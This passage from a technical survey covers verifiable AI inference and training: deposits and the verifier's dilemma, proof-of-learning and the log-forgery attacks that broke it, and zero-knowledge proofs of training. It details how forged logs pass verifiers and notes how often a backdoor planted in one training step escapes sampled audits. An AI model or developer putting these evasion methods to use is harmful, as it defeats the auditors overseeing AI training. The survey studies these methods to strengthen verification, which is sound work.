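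These experiments don't rule out better attacks. If a provider falsifies one value in a layer of 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B, a single path has at most a 1/4,096 chance of detecting it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 12,000 paths. Soundness against arbitrary cheating therefore remains an open problem for language models. The protocol also isn't zero-knowledge, because every check reveals weights and intermediate values.

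*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes another check that requires little computation, for customers who already encrypt their prompts. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions, which the provider can't distinguish from the rest, and compares the model's scores for them with a precomputed list. One step of fine-tuning changed the scores by at least 471 on the measure used, while honest runs differed by at most 11. But a provider that processes only a random half of the tokens passes about one time in eight. The method also requires open weights and an encryption scheme that is much slower than ordinary inference.

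### How large a deposit has to be

A check that often misses cheating can still deter it if the penalty is large enough. Strangers who sell computation to a decentralized network may have no reputation to lose and can be hard to sue, so the network can require a deposit and confiscate it if they are caught cheating.

Let F be the fee for a job and g the amount a provider saves by cheating. The network catches a false result with probability p, in which case the provider loses its deposit D and doesn't get the fee. Cheating gains g and has an expected penalty of p(D + F), so honesty pays better if

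p × (D + F) > g.

The fee is usually small compared with the deposit, so, roughly, the probability of a check times the deposit must exceed the gain.

Suppose a job pays $10. Running the promised model costs the provider $6, and running a cheaper one costs $1, so cheating saves $5. With a $100 deposit, a provider caught cheating loses $110 including the payment, so the network has to check more than 5/110 of the jobs, or about 4.5%, to deter cheating. With the 1/4,096 detection probability from the previous example, the deposit would have to be about $20,500.

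Deposits also have to cover what a provider can gain by cheating before it is penalized. If the provider handles 1,000 jobs a day and penalties take a week, it could cheat on 7,000 jobs and save $35,000. A single $100 deposit would be far too small to deter this. The network would need either one deposit of about $35,000 or a separate $100 deposit for each open job, which would tie up $700,000.

### The verifier's dilemma

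So far, p has been fixed, but in an open network it depends on whether anyone finds checking worthwhile. Suppose a checker spends $6 to re-run a job and receives half of the $100 deposit if the result is false. Checking is profitable only if more than 12% of results are false, because 12% of $50 is $6. This leads to the verifier's dilemma, in which nobody checks if providers are nearly always honest, and providers can then cheat safely.

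Conway and colleagues analyse it as a game and find that neither side can settle on a fixed choice. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. With the numbers above, the provider cheats on 12% of jobs and the checker re-runs 4.5%, so about 11.5% of all jobs end with a false result that nobody detects.

Raising the deposit alone doesn't reduce cheating. With a deposit of $1,000 and the same $50 reward, the checker needs to re-run only 0.5% of jobs to keep the provider indifferent between cheating and doing the work honestly, and the provider still cheats on 12% of jobs. If the reward also rises tenfold, to $500, cheating falls to 1.2%. But if the reward is very large, a provider could challenge itself under a second identity and get part of its deposit back.

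Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" that penalises validators who don't check. The provider first publishes only a hash of its result. Each validator combines the result with its own address and hashes them, and must respond if the hash falls below a threshold. A validator that hasn't run the model can't tell whether it has to respond. Checking is then worthwhile even if nobody cheats, as long as

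(probability of having to respond) × (penalty for silence) > (cost of checking).

If validators must respond 1% of the time and checking costs $6, the penalty must exceed $600. Conway and colleagues give an example in which running the model costs $0.001, validators must respond 0.1% of the time, and the penalty is $1. They put the extra cost at $0.002 per request. A $1 penalty only breaks even, so a slightly larger one would be safer.

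That figure excludes the computation used for checking. If the scheme works, every validator runs every job, so a network with ten validators does eleven times the necessary computation. Validators could also save work by sharing one result among themselves, which would undermine the independence the scheme relies on.

Proof-of-sampling schemes are cheaper. The network picks a random share of jobs and pays checkers to re-run them, whether or not they find a false result. In the example, checking 5% of jobs at $6 each adds an average of $0.30 to the cost of each $10 job. A lazy checker could confirm every result without re-running anything, so the network also needs to insert some false results to test the checkers, or compare several checkers' answers.

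### What networks use

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, runs a market for machine-learning computation. According to Gensyn, its public test network is a rollup, a separate ledger that relies on Ethereum for security. One of the network's applications is an evaluation service built on Verde. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* presents the service as an alternative to grading with closed models, which can change without notice.

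Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, a page that accompanied the listing of Gensyn's token, reports more than 230,000 model trainings on the test network. It also reports over 87,000 traders and $4.88 million in volume for one sports market during the trial of Delphi, Gensyn's betting platform. The money was probably not real, because AAP's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*, a press release from December 2025, says "real value and game theoretic security" were planned for the main network. The figures show that people used the applications, but they don't include the number of disputes, re-runs or confiscated deposits, so they are little help in judging whether the checking works.

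The main network opened on 22 April 2026 with Delphi, which uses an AI model to settle bets, as its first application. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, the platform fixes the model's weights in advance, and anyone can re-run the model's decision with Gensyn's reproducible software. Re-running one decision is a much smaller task than checking a training run. Binance lists products for auditable training only as a goal for the third quarter of 2026.

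Prime Intellect used re-execution, through TOPLOC, to check contributors' work in an actual training project, INTELLECT-2. Because TOPLOC tolerates rounding differences, it can't settle disputes as exactly as Verde can.

*Fortytwo* reports that ORA Protocol's opML service has run millions of inferences "without successful attacks". This claim is second-hand, and a lack of known attacks is weak evidence of security because false results go unnoticed unless someone re-runs the inference.

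A contract that checks a cryptographic proof of every result needs neither a challenge window nor volunteers to re-run the model. Conway and colleagues already use a small zero-knowledge proof in opML to show the contract that the parties have moved correctly from the first stage of a dispute to the second. Proving a whole inference to a contract is harder. Even DeepProve's proofs for small models take a second or more to check, probably far too long for a program that every computer in the network has to run. FlashProve's proofs, at nearly 19 MB each, would also be too large to post for each request. The prover could make a second, much smaller proof that the first one is valid, but that would add to the proving work.

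## Proof-of-learning and the attacks that broke it

Refereed delegation requires at least two parties to do the whole training run. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed reducing this computation by having one party train the model and keep a log, while a verifier re-runs only parts of the training. The re-run only has to end up close to the logged results, not match them bit for bit, so both sides can use ordinary GPUs and software.

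Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, the real owner can produce a training log and the thief supposedly can't. A company that spreads its training over many rented machines could also use the logs to check that each worker did its share. In both cases the log is evidence of work done. A thief gains nothing from forging a log if that takes as much computation as training a model from scratch, so Jia and colleagues count a forgery as a successful attack only if it takes less computation than honest training.

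### The log and the check

The trainer saves a checkpoint to a log every k steps. The log also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have had it first.

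The verifier first checks the starting weights. Training from scratch starts with random numbers from a standard distribution, and a statistical test compares the first checkpoint with that distribution. Without this test, a thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a very lucky random initialization. For one small image classifier, the test detected, after an average of seven training steps, that the weights were no longer random, when the network was barely better than guessing. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model has to supply a log for that model too.

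Next, the verifier picks some segments of the log. For each one it loads the checkpoint W(t), repeats the k steps with the logged batches and settings, and gets its own result W′(t+k). The segment passes if

distance between W′(t+k) and W(t+k) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ must be larger than the error that hardware noise causes in an honest re-run and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Each dataset is a standard set of 50,000 small training images, and each run took 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps).

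Repeating all 78,000 training steps of a ResNet-20, with the same starting weights and the same batches, produced a model almost as far from the original as an independent one. On a scale where the distance between independent models is 1, the error was 0.955, compared with about 0.001 for repeating a single step. The verifier therefore needs checkpoints along the way.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the verifier's computation but takes more storage. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take 0.54 MB at 16 bits each. One checkpoint per epoch adds up to 108 MB, and one per step to 42 GB. If the verifier re-runs one segment per epoch, it repeats 26% of the training when segments are 100 steps long and 0.26% when they are one step long. For a model with 7 billion weights, a single checkpoint takes 14 GB, so a thousand take 14 TB.

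The verifier also needs the training data. Even if it re-runs only one step per epoch, Jia and colleagues' formula implies that the verifier will see about 40% of the examples.

### Why forging was supposed to be hard

Suppose a thief trains a new model for a while, then claims that the next step produced the stolen model. The log contains one enormous jump among 78,000 genuine steps, and a verifier who checks 200 steps at random has only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. Jia and colleagues therefore have the verifier check the Q segments in each epoch that moved the weights furthest, which puts the jump among the first segments checked.

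A thief could also try to run training backwards from the stolen weights. Each backward step requires finding earlier weights that one training step would turn into the current ones. Even checking a guess takes a gradient computation, which is as much work as an honest training step. Larger backward steps were tried to save work, but their errors grew quickly. In experiments, the weights reached after 50 backward steps also failed the randomness test.

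The thief could train forwards and add a term to the objective that pulls the weights towards the stolen model. But the log has to include the objective, so the added term would be visible.

Jia and colleagues state in their abstract that forging a proof takes at least as much work as honest training, but their supporting argument is narrower. They present the claim about running training backwards as a conjecture, and their other arguments cover only the forgeries they considered. They did not rule out a log whose steps are false but close enough to pass verification.

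### Doctored training images

Later in 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced such logs in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their forger makes up the checkpoints first, then alters the training images until a re-run seems to confirm them. The method borrows from adversarial examples, which are images with imperceptible changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

In the simplest version of the attack, the forger trains honestly for a short time, then alters one batch of images so that training on it moves the weights all the way to those of the stolen model. This failed, with an error of 0.28 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.03 for an honest log. Zhang and colleagues describe this version as a straw man.

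The versions of the attack that worked require much less of the doctored images. The forger places the checkpoints so close together that neighbouring ones differ by less than the tolerance. The images then only have to keep training from changing the weights much, because a re-run that barely changes them still ends close enough to the next checkpoint. Images that the model already classifies almost perfectly do this, since they leave hardly any error to correct.

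The forger also needs a starting point that passes the randomness test but isn't too far from the stolen model. Zhang and colleagues draw legitimate random weights and then rearrange them, putting the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The rearranged weights still pass because the test checks only their distribution.

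Each forged step takes about 31 gradient computations, but the forged run can be much shorter than the real one. A log of 1,000 steps takes about 31,000 computations, or 40% of the 78,000 in honest training. With too few steps the checkpoints are too far apart to pass, and with too many the forgery takes longer than honest training. In between, the attack succeeded on all three models tested:

| Model and data | Steps, doctoring one batch at a time | Steps, doctoring 100 batches together |
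|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

The attack also worked when the forger's images were different from the original trainer's, so comparing the two datasets wouldn't expose the doctored copies. The forger finished sooner than the honest trainer, even on a much slower GPU.

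### Attacks that need no training

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had proposed the protocol, agreed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it was broken, but thought that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a weak configuration of it.

They could not get the single-jump version to work at all. A plausible reason is that the forger would have to control 270,000 weights precisely using CIFAR-10 images, each of which consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. However, Zhang and colleagues had not relied on that version either.

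Fang and colleagues object more seriously to the versions of the attack that worked, because the verifier should choose the settings, not the forger. The experiments used segments of 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of 0.1, which lets a re-run differ from the log by a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues reduced these to 10 steps and 0.01, the attack on CIFAR-100 no longer worked. Doctored images can't make the gradient exactly zero, partly because software adds small constants for numerical stability, so a strict enough verifier would reject the log.

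Fang and colleagues then showed that the forger doesn't need doctored images. In their "infinitesimal update" attack, the forger places the checkpoints along a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen model and claims to have used an extremely small learning rate.

Suppose the line has length 1, in the same units as before, and the log divides it into 780 segments of about 0.0013 each. When the verifier re-runs a segment, the tiny learning rate barely moves the weights, so they end up about 0.0013 from the logged result. The segment passes if the tolerance is 0.008. If the verifier lowers the tolerance, the forger can divide the line into more segments, while honest logs begin to fail because of hardware noise.

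The forger computes no gradients, and forging each checkpoint takes less work than one forward pass. The data in the log can be random. The forged logs passed verification for both of the original test models, even when the verifier checked every segment.

Their other attack, "blindfold top-Q", exploits the verifier's rule of checking only the Q segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch. The forger trains Q genuine segments with a very large learning rate, so that they have the largest changes, and fills in the rest by linear interpolation. With Q = 5, the verifier examined only the five genuine segments and found nothing wrong. The forger does roughly as much training as the verifier repeats. If segments are ten steps long, that is 50 of the 390 steps in each epoch, or 13%. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this attack in 2021 and suggested a larger Q, extra random checks, or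 tests of the model's accuracy during training.

### Bad settings and deeper problems

Zhang and colleagues showed that someone could forge a log with less computation than training requires, which refuted the original claim. Fang and colleagues correctly noted that this attack depended on settings that favored the attacker. A verifier who read only about the 2021 attack might have shortened the segments and assumed that this solved the problem.

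Tuning the verifier's parameters can't stop the infinitesimal update attack, because any fixed tolerance accepts a small enough update. The blindfold attack works because the forger can predict what the verifier will check. Both attacks exploit design mistakes that have fairly simple remedies.

Fang and colleagues also identify open problems, including how to set the tolerance. They prove that for each step there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest runs. But its value depends on the hardware, the software, the weights and the training settings, and no theory exists for calculating it. If forged steps can fall within the range of honest noise, no tolerance will separate them from honest steps.

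Partial checking has a similar gap. The verifier wants a small set of segments whose correctness implies that the rest are correct, but nobody knows how to find such a set or whether one always exists.

The hardest problem is that someone who knows the final weights might be able to find a genuine sequence of training steps that leads to them, with less work than the original training took. Every step would be valid, so the verifier would not detect this even by re-running them all without noise. For simple models whose training has only one best solution, anyone who trains to the end reaches the same weights, but neural networks have many possible end points. Researchers don't understand well enough which ones training can reach, from where, and with how much computation. Fang and colleagues therefore conclude that a provably robust protocol has to wait for a better theory of optimization.

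No such shortcut is known. The final weights of independent ResNet-20 runs were about 71 units apart, although the weights had a length of only about 55, so a forger is very unlikely to reach the stolen model by chance. Fang and colleagues also tested whether choosing the order of the data could steer a new model towards the stolen one. None of the individual training images moved it closer. When they tried to invent images that would, getting closer to the stolen model tended to make the training objective worse. These experiments are reassuring but cover only a few strategies.

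### Repairs

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that shrinks with the movement to stop the infinitesimal update attack. The distance between the two results must be smaller than both the logged movement and the re-run movement. In the example, the re-run hardly moves, so a difference of 0.0013 is far too large. They report that this rule stopped all the attacks known at the time. The verifier would presumably also have to check segments other than the largest ones to stop the blindfold attack.

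The rule is still quite loose, because it allows the logged movement to point almost 60 degrees away from the true one. A forger who did some real training might be able to use that freedom to steer towards a chosen model.

Bit-identical re-runs would remove the need for a tolerance. When Jia and colleagues turned on the deterministic settings available in 2021, the error over a full ResNet-20 run fell only from 0.955 to 0.569, and accuracy dropped by more than a percentage point. Srivastava and colleagues' rounding logs and the reproducible operators in *Verde* have since made exact repetition possible, with the overheads described earlier.

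Another idea is to prevent the trainer from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions a 2023 protocol that does this and also tests what the model has memorised, but notes that its designers tested it only against single attacks, not combinations.

The repairs address different attacks, so a verifier would need several of them:

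| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamped log | A thief who claims the model after its owner has | A false log by the first person to claim the model |
| Hashes of all the data, published with the log | Inventing data only for the segments under examination | Doctoring the data before publication |
| Random segments, chosen after the log is fixed | The blindfold attack | A few false segments among many |
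| Tolerance relative to movement | The infinitesimal update attack and closely spaced checkpoints | Deviations smaller than the tolerance |
| Bit-identical re-runs | Any false segment that the verifier re-runs | A cheap log with only valid steps |
| Starting weights fixed from outside | Rearranging the weights to start near the stolen model | Drawing a line from the required start |

In ownership disputes, the timestamp probably matters most. An owner who publishes a signed log before releasing the model has a strong claim even if a thief can forge a log later. A timestamp is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know how a developer trained its own model, because the developer has no rival claimant, already has the final weights, and can prepare a false log before publishing anything. Publishing commitments during training helps only if the developer hasn't secretly finished the model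 beforehand.

### Statistical tests instead of re-runs

Some later schemes look for statistical signs of honest training in the log, which avoids sharing the data. Chang, Jiang and colleagues broke one that examined six properties of the checkpoints, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024). Their forger started from the stolen model and trained backwards on wrongly labelled data, with an extra term pulling the weights towards the real starting point. Five properties were the same for the honest and forged logs. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should have been smaller for the honest log, but it was 0.021 for the honest log and 0.019 for the forged one. The forger in this test knew the real starting weights, contrary to the original scheme's assumption.

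Chang and colleagues propose a different test. The verifier constructs artificial images that would push a model along the logged path, trains new models on them, and measures how well these models classify real images. The test relies on the idea that a genuine path contains more information about the real training data than a forged one. When several people claim a model, the one whose log gives the highest accuracy wins.

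With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest log's accuracy was 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery, depending on the model and data. With smaller sets, a forgery often had higher accuracy. The strongest forger trained on real data, but with a hidden term in the program that pulled the weights towards the stolen model. The method also needs an honest claimant to compare against, so it is poorly suited to auditing a single developer.

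### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to work on proof-of-learning. *PoLO* (2025) combines it with a chain of watermarks, hidden marks in the model that identify its owner. *PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check language-model training as it runs to catch backdoors early. *OVIG* (2026) uses gradient signals in a challenge-based scheme similar to opML.

Two systems from autumn 2026 again re-run a random part of the log. They include several of the repairs above, but neither shows that forging a log must take as much work as training.

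In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer puts each epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then picks segments using randomness generated after the root is published, and measures the error in each segment relative to how far the weights moved during it. If 10% of the segments are fake, a log has at most about a 35% chance of passing ten checks and less than a 5% chance of passing 29.

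In tests on three small networks, 31% to 49% of the logs with 10% fake segments passed ten random checks. About 35% would be expected to pass even if the checks caught every fake segment they drew. Most of the excess was due to chance in which segments were drawn, but one log passed because the only suspicious segment drawn was partly genuine and the tolerance was loose. For one type of network, hardware noise raised the tolerance to as much as 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

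The re-runs took less than 1.5 seconds per log. Nguyen and colleagues also tested statistical detectors, which did little better than chance at telling fake logs from real ones when the forger had copied genuine statistics. Building their own detector requires a full reference run, which brings total verification time to 1.5 to 2.3 times that of retraining the model. Because the re-runs caught nearly all the cheating, a verifier might reasonably skip the detector, but the reference run is also used to set the tolerance.

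The protocol still has gaps. A trainer who sees the random draws after each epoch can fake the rest of the run after the last draw. The protocol also doesn't yet require each segment to begin where the previous one ended, so a trainer could log one run and submit the model from another. A trainer who changes only one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, has at most a 12% chance of being caught. Nguyen and colleagues used networks with at most 500,000 weights and did not test logs forged to survive re-running, which Zhang and Fang used to break the original.

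In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) work at a much larger scale, with language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Saving every checkpoint would take too much space, so the trainer records a short fingerprint of the weights at each step. The trainer computes it by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to a few columns, and hashing the result. Changing only a few weights would alter the fingerprint, so a change that preserves it has to affect many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect when the system replays random steps. For the 2-billion-weight model, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

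The replays happen on the trainer's side, while the full weights are still available, so the scheme has to prevent the trainer from faking them. Liu and Sharma sign the log with a small program, disguised so that the trainer can't read or alter its code. They assume that the trainer can't imitate this program or extract its keys, which is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the computer it runs on. A zero-knowledge virtual machine could replace the disguised program and remove the assumption, but it would be slower.

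## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training proves that the declared algorithm, starting from committed weights W(0) and using committed data, produces the committed final weights W(T) after T steps. The verifier needs neither the data nor the weights. The proof covers every step, whereas replaying random parts of a training log leaves most steps unchecked. The witness consists of the data and all the weights, activations and gradients from training.

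As with proof-of-learning, the starting weights need a public origin, such as an agreed random seed or a published model. Otherwise, the developer could start from an already trained model.

### The equations of a gradient step

For one layer with weights W, input X and a ReLU, a training step looks like this:

```
Forward:   Z   = X W          A   = ReLU(Z)
Backward:  G_Z = G_A ⊙ S      G_W = Xᵀ G_Z      G_X = G_Z Wᵀ
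Update:    W'  = W − η G_W
```

Each G is the gradient for the array in its subscript. G_A comes from the next layer, and G_X goes to the previous one. S has a 1 wherever Z is positive and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and η is the learning rate.

The simplest model multiplies its input by a single weight. Suppose the weight is 2, and a training example has input 3 and correct answer 10. The forward pass gives 6. If the error is ½(6 − 10)², the gradient is (6 − 10) × 3 = −12. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2.12.

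For each layer, the forward pass has one matrix product and the backward pass has two, so the proof has to cover three products instead of one. The backward equations also reuse X and S, so the prover has to keep the forward values or recompute them. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model with VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The prover can run on an 80 GB GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

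The update above takes little work to prove, but language models usually train with a more complicated rule called AdamW:

```
m' = β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v' = β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
w' = w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − η λ w
```

Here g is the gradient for one weight w, and m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. The hats mark a correction for the first few steps, ε prevents division by zero, and λ shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The prover has to compute a square root and a division for every trainable weight, commit to m and v, and carry them to the next step.

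The order of the examples also affects the result. Suppose the one-weight model has a second example, with input 1 and correct answer 1. Training on the first example and then the second gives a weight of 2.1088, while the reverse order gives 2.1109. A developer who could choose the order could try many orders and keep the model it liked best, or never use some of the examples. So the developer should commit to the data first, and a random seed from an outside source should then determine the batches. The same applies to any other randomness in training, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

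*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes VFT, a system with two ways to choose batches. In public mode, the verifier recomputes the choice from a shared seed. In private mode, the proof shows that each example belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which one it is. But private mode uses a secret seed, and a developer who can choose that seed can try several.

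### Keeping the proof short

The obvious way to prove a whole training run is to prove each step separately and check that every step starts with the weights the previous one produced. The verifier's work then grows with the length of the run. Checking a VeriLoRA proof takes 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step, so checking a million steps would take 22 to 43 days.

Recursion avoids this. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it checked one. The proof for step t establishes two things:

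1. The prover has a valid proof that the first t − 1 steps lead from the committed W(0) to the committed W(t − 1).
2. One more step leads from W(t − 1) to the committed W(t).

The proof for each training step also covers the steps before it, so a verifier needs to check only the final proof. That proof is about as long for a million steps as for ten.

Recursion adds the work of proving each check and doesn't reduce the work of proving the steps. It therefore suits proof systems whose checks need few equations. In a simple chain, each proof also can't start until the previous one is finished. VFT instead proves the steps in parallel and merges the proofs in pairs, which takes 20 rounds of merging for a million steps.

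zkDL, by Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), combines steps without recursion. For each ReLU, the prover commits to the absolute values |Z| and the signs S. Three equations then cover both directions of training:

Z = |Z| ⊙ (2S − 1), A = |Z| ⊙ S, G_Z = G_A ⊙ S.

The verifier checks all three at once with a random combination. Because the prover has committed to the values on both sides of every ReLU, the proof doesn't have to follow the order of the layers or steps. The prover can stack matrix products of the same shape and run one sumcheck over the stack. Stacking 1,024 products adds ten rounds to that sumcheck but replaces 1,024 separate ones. The prover needs the intermediate values of all the stacked steps, which presumably limits how many steps it can combine.

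### What the systems have proved

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg et al., 2023) presented an early practical proof of training for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. zkDL and Kaizen (2024) extended such proofs to networks with several layers, and VeriLoRA and VFT extended them to fine-tuning language models. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for the image classifier VGG-11.

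The last column of the table multiplies the time per step by a million.

| System | Training task | Proving time per step | Output | A million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million weights, 64 images per step | Under 1 s | Stacked proof | Under 12 days |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 min | Recursive proof | 29 years |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning, 3–13 billion weights, one text per step | 122–249 s | Separate proofs, with 136–233 MB of commitments | 3.9–7.9 years |
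| VFT | Fine-tuning, unnamed base model | 16.8–31.2 s | Recursive proof of 4–6 MB | 194–361 days |

VeriLoRA and VFT both prove fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but LoRA trains only 65,536 if B has eight columns and A has eight rows. The forward and backward passes still use the original weights, so the proof must also cover multiplications by those weights.

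Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who first published VeriLoRA under the title *zkLoRA*, timed the commitments separately, at 156 to 554 seconds. The prover can reuse its commitments to the fixed weights, but not those to intermediate values, so part of that time probably recurs at every step. Even without the commitment time, Xia and colleagues put the time to prove a step at about a thousand times the time to run it. The 2025 paper's formula for the backward pass also omits the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. This may be only an error in the text, but if the code had the same error, it would produce valid proofs of wrong gradients.

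VFT's times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's. Akgül and colleagues used 64 texts per step and don't name the base model. Their formula for the computation required counts the trainable weights and attention but not the products with the fixed weights, which should be a large part of the total. They also allow each updated weight to differ slightly from the exact result, to cover rounding and approximated functions. As with proof-of-learning, a developer could use that tolerance at every step to push the weights in a direction of its choice.

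The prover can work on many steps at once, so proving a million steps wouldn't have to take years. With a thousand GPUs, VeriLoRA's 7.9 years would shrink to about three days, but the total amount of computation would stay the same. At a thousandfold overhead, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion.

Proving fine-tuning is more realistic. One pass through the larger English dataset in VFT's tests takes about 3,000 steps, which would take 14 to 26 hours to prove at the reported rates. VeriLoRA would need 4 to 9 days for 3,000 steps if each step used one text, and up to 64 times as long with VFT's batch size. If the auditor cares only about the finished model's performance, zkLLMPoT takes much less computation because it doesn't prove the training.

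All four systems prove an integer or fixed-point version of the training. Small differences from floating-point training build up over many steps, so the proof covers the released model only if that model came from the integer or fixed-point run. In VFT's tests, training this way raised perplexity by 2–3%.

### A proposal for frontier training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving random parts of the actual floating-point pre-training run. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training a language model. Their main example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and they assume a training budget of $100 million. The idea of proving only a sample of steps goes back at least to VeriML (2021), which covered linear models and shallow networks.

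The protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the data and a detailed specification of the training step. The auditor picks random examples, and the developer proves one complete step on them.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six arrays per layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the output of attention. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, so it can't change or reorder them later.
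3. A device on the cables between servers independently hashes the traffic.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals a random seed, which it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer has to prove.
5. The developer reloads the weights for those steps, repeats the computation and makes the proofs.

The network device prevents the developer from inventing consistent commitments for a computation that never ran. Servers in a large training run constantly exchange gradients and other values. If the software is deterministic, the specification determines where each value should appear in the traffic, so a proof can show that a committed number matches the bytes sent over the cable. An auditor could install its own passive device or use signed software on a programmable network card, which is less secure. Neither records traffic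 between GPUs inside the same server.

The proofs run in a zero-knowledge virtual machine with special circuits for floating-point operations. To check a multiplication and addition, the circuit splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, computes the result with integers, and applies the chip's rounding rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate this takes about 90 constraints (equations the proof has to cover). At their assumed speed of a million constraints per second, a GPU could prove about 11,000 of these operations per second, while an H100 can perform hundreds of trillions.

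Freivalds' check can't close this gap because its two sides add the numbers in different orders, so rounding would make even honest results fail. Instead, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, and the proof recomputes those entries exactly. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^-20. If only 0.1% are wrong, the auditor must pick 46,052 entries to keep that chance the same.

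### What the estimates rest on

Most of the figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the complete system.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimized software |
| Proving the challenges | 0.33% | Estimate from constraint counts |
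| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimate |

Together, these overheads come to about 2–10% of the training budget. The hashing estimate assumes improvements to a simpler program that adds 1.6–3.3%. Each multiplication could require 50 to 150 constraints, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

Storage could also be a problem. One copy of the weights takes 810 GB, so saving the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 TB, and saving them from all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81 PB. The developer would have to answer challenges before deleting the old weights, or save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. Checking an AdamW update also requires two running averages for each weight, which the 810 GB doesn't include.

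The 0.33% covers 10,000 challenges about single operations, 600 about one or more layers, and only ten about a complete step. If 1% of steps were false, ten random steps would have about a 10% chance of including one. The smaller challenges add coverage, but each finds a problem only if it checks an incorrect operation. Checking 1,000 complete steps would reduce the chance of missing the false 1% to about 0.004%, but would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Even then, a developer who falsified a single step out of 100,000, for example to plant a backdoor, would have a 99% chance of escaping detection.

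*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) had estimated the overhead of proving training at about 500,000-fold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this overhead comes from the older methods and is not a fundamental limit. But the two figures are for different guarantees, and most of the saving comes from checking less. The older estimate assumes a proof of the whole computation. The new method checks only a sample of the entries in each step, and using it on all 100,000 steps would still cost $1.4 billion at $14,000 per step, or 14 times the training budget. The $14,000 is also for a step with 2,048 tokens, while frontier training typically processes millions of tokens per step.

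The riskiest part of the plan is the backward pass. zkDL and Kaizen have proved backward passes with fixed-point numbers, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has done so with native floating-point arithmetic for a model of even a million weights. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They also expect 100 to 1,000 undetected chip errors in a run of this size, and an honest developer couldn't reproduce the affected results. If the auditor excuses such failures, a dishonest developer could pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

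The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both important for current frontier models. For a mixture of experts, the developer would also have to commit to and prove the choice of experts for each token. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs and a score for each, so the proof would have to cover how the model generated the outputs and how the developer scored them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with math and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can compute the score. If another neural network assigns the scores, that network needs its own proof of training.

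## Proofs about training data: origin, exclusion and deletion

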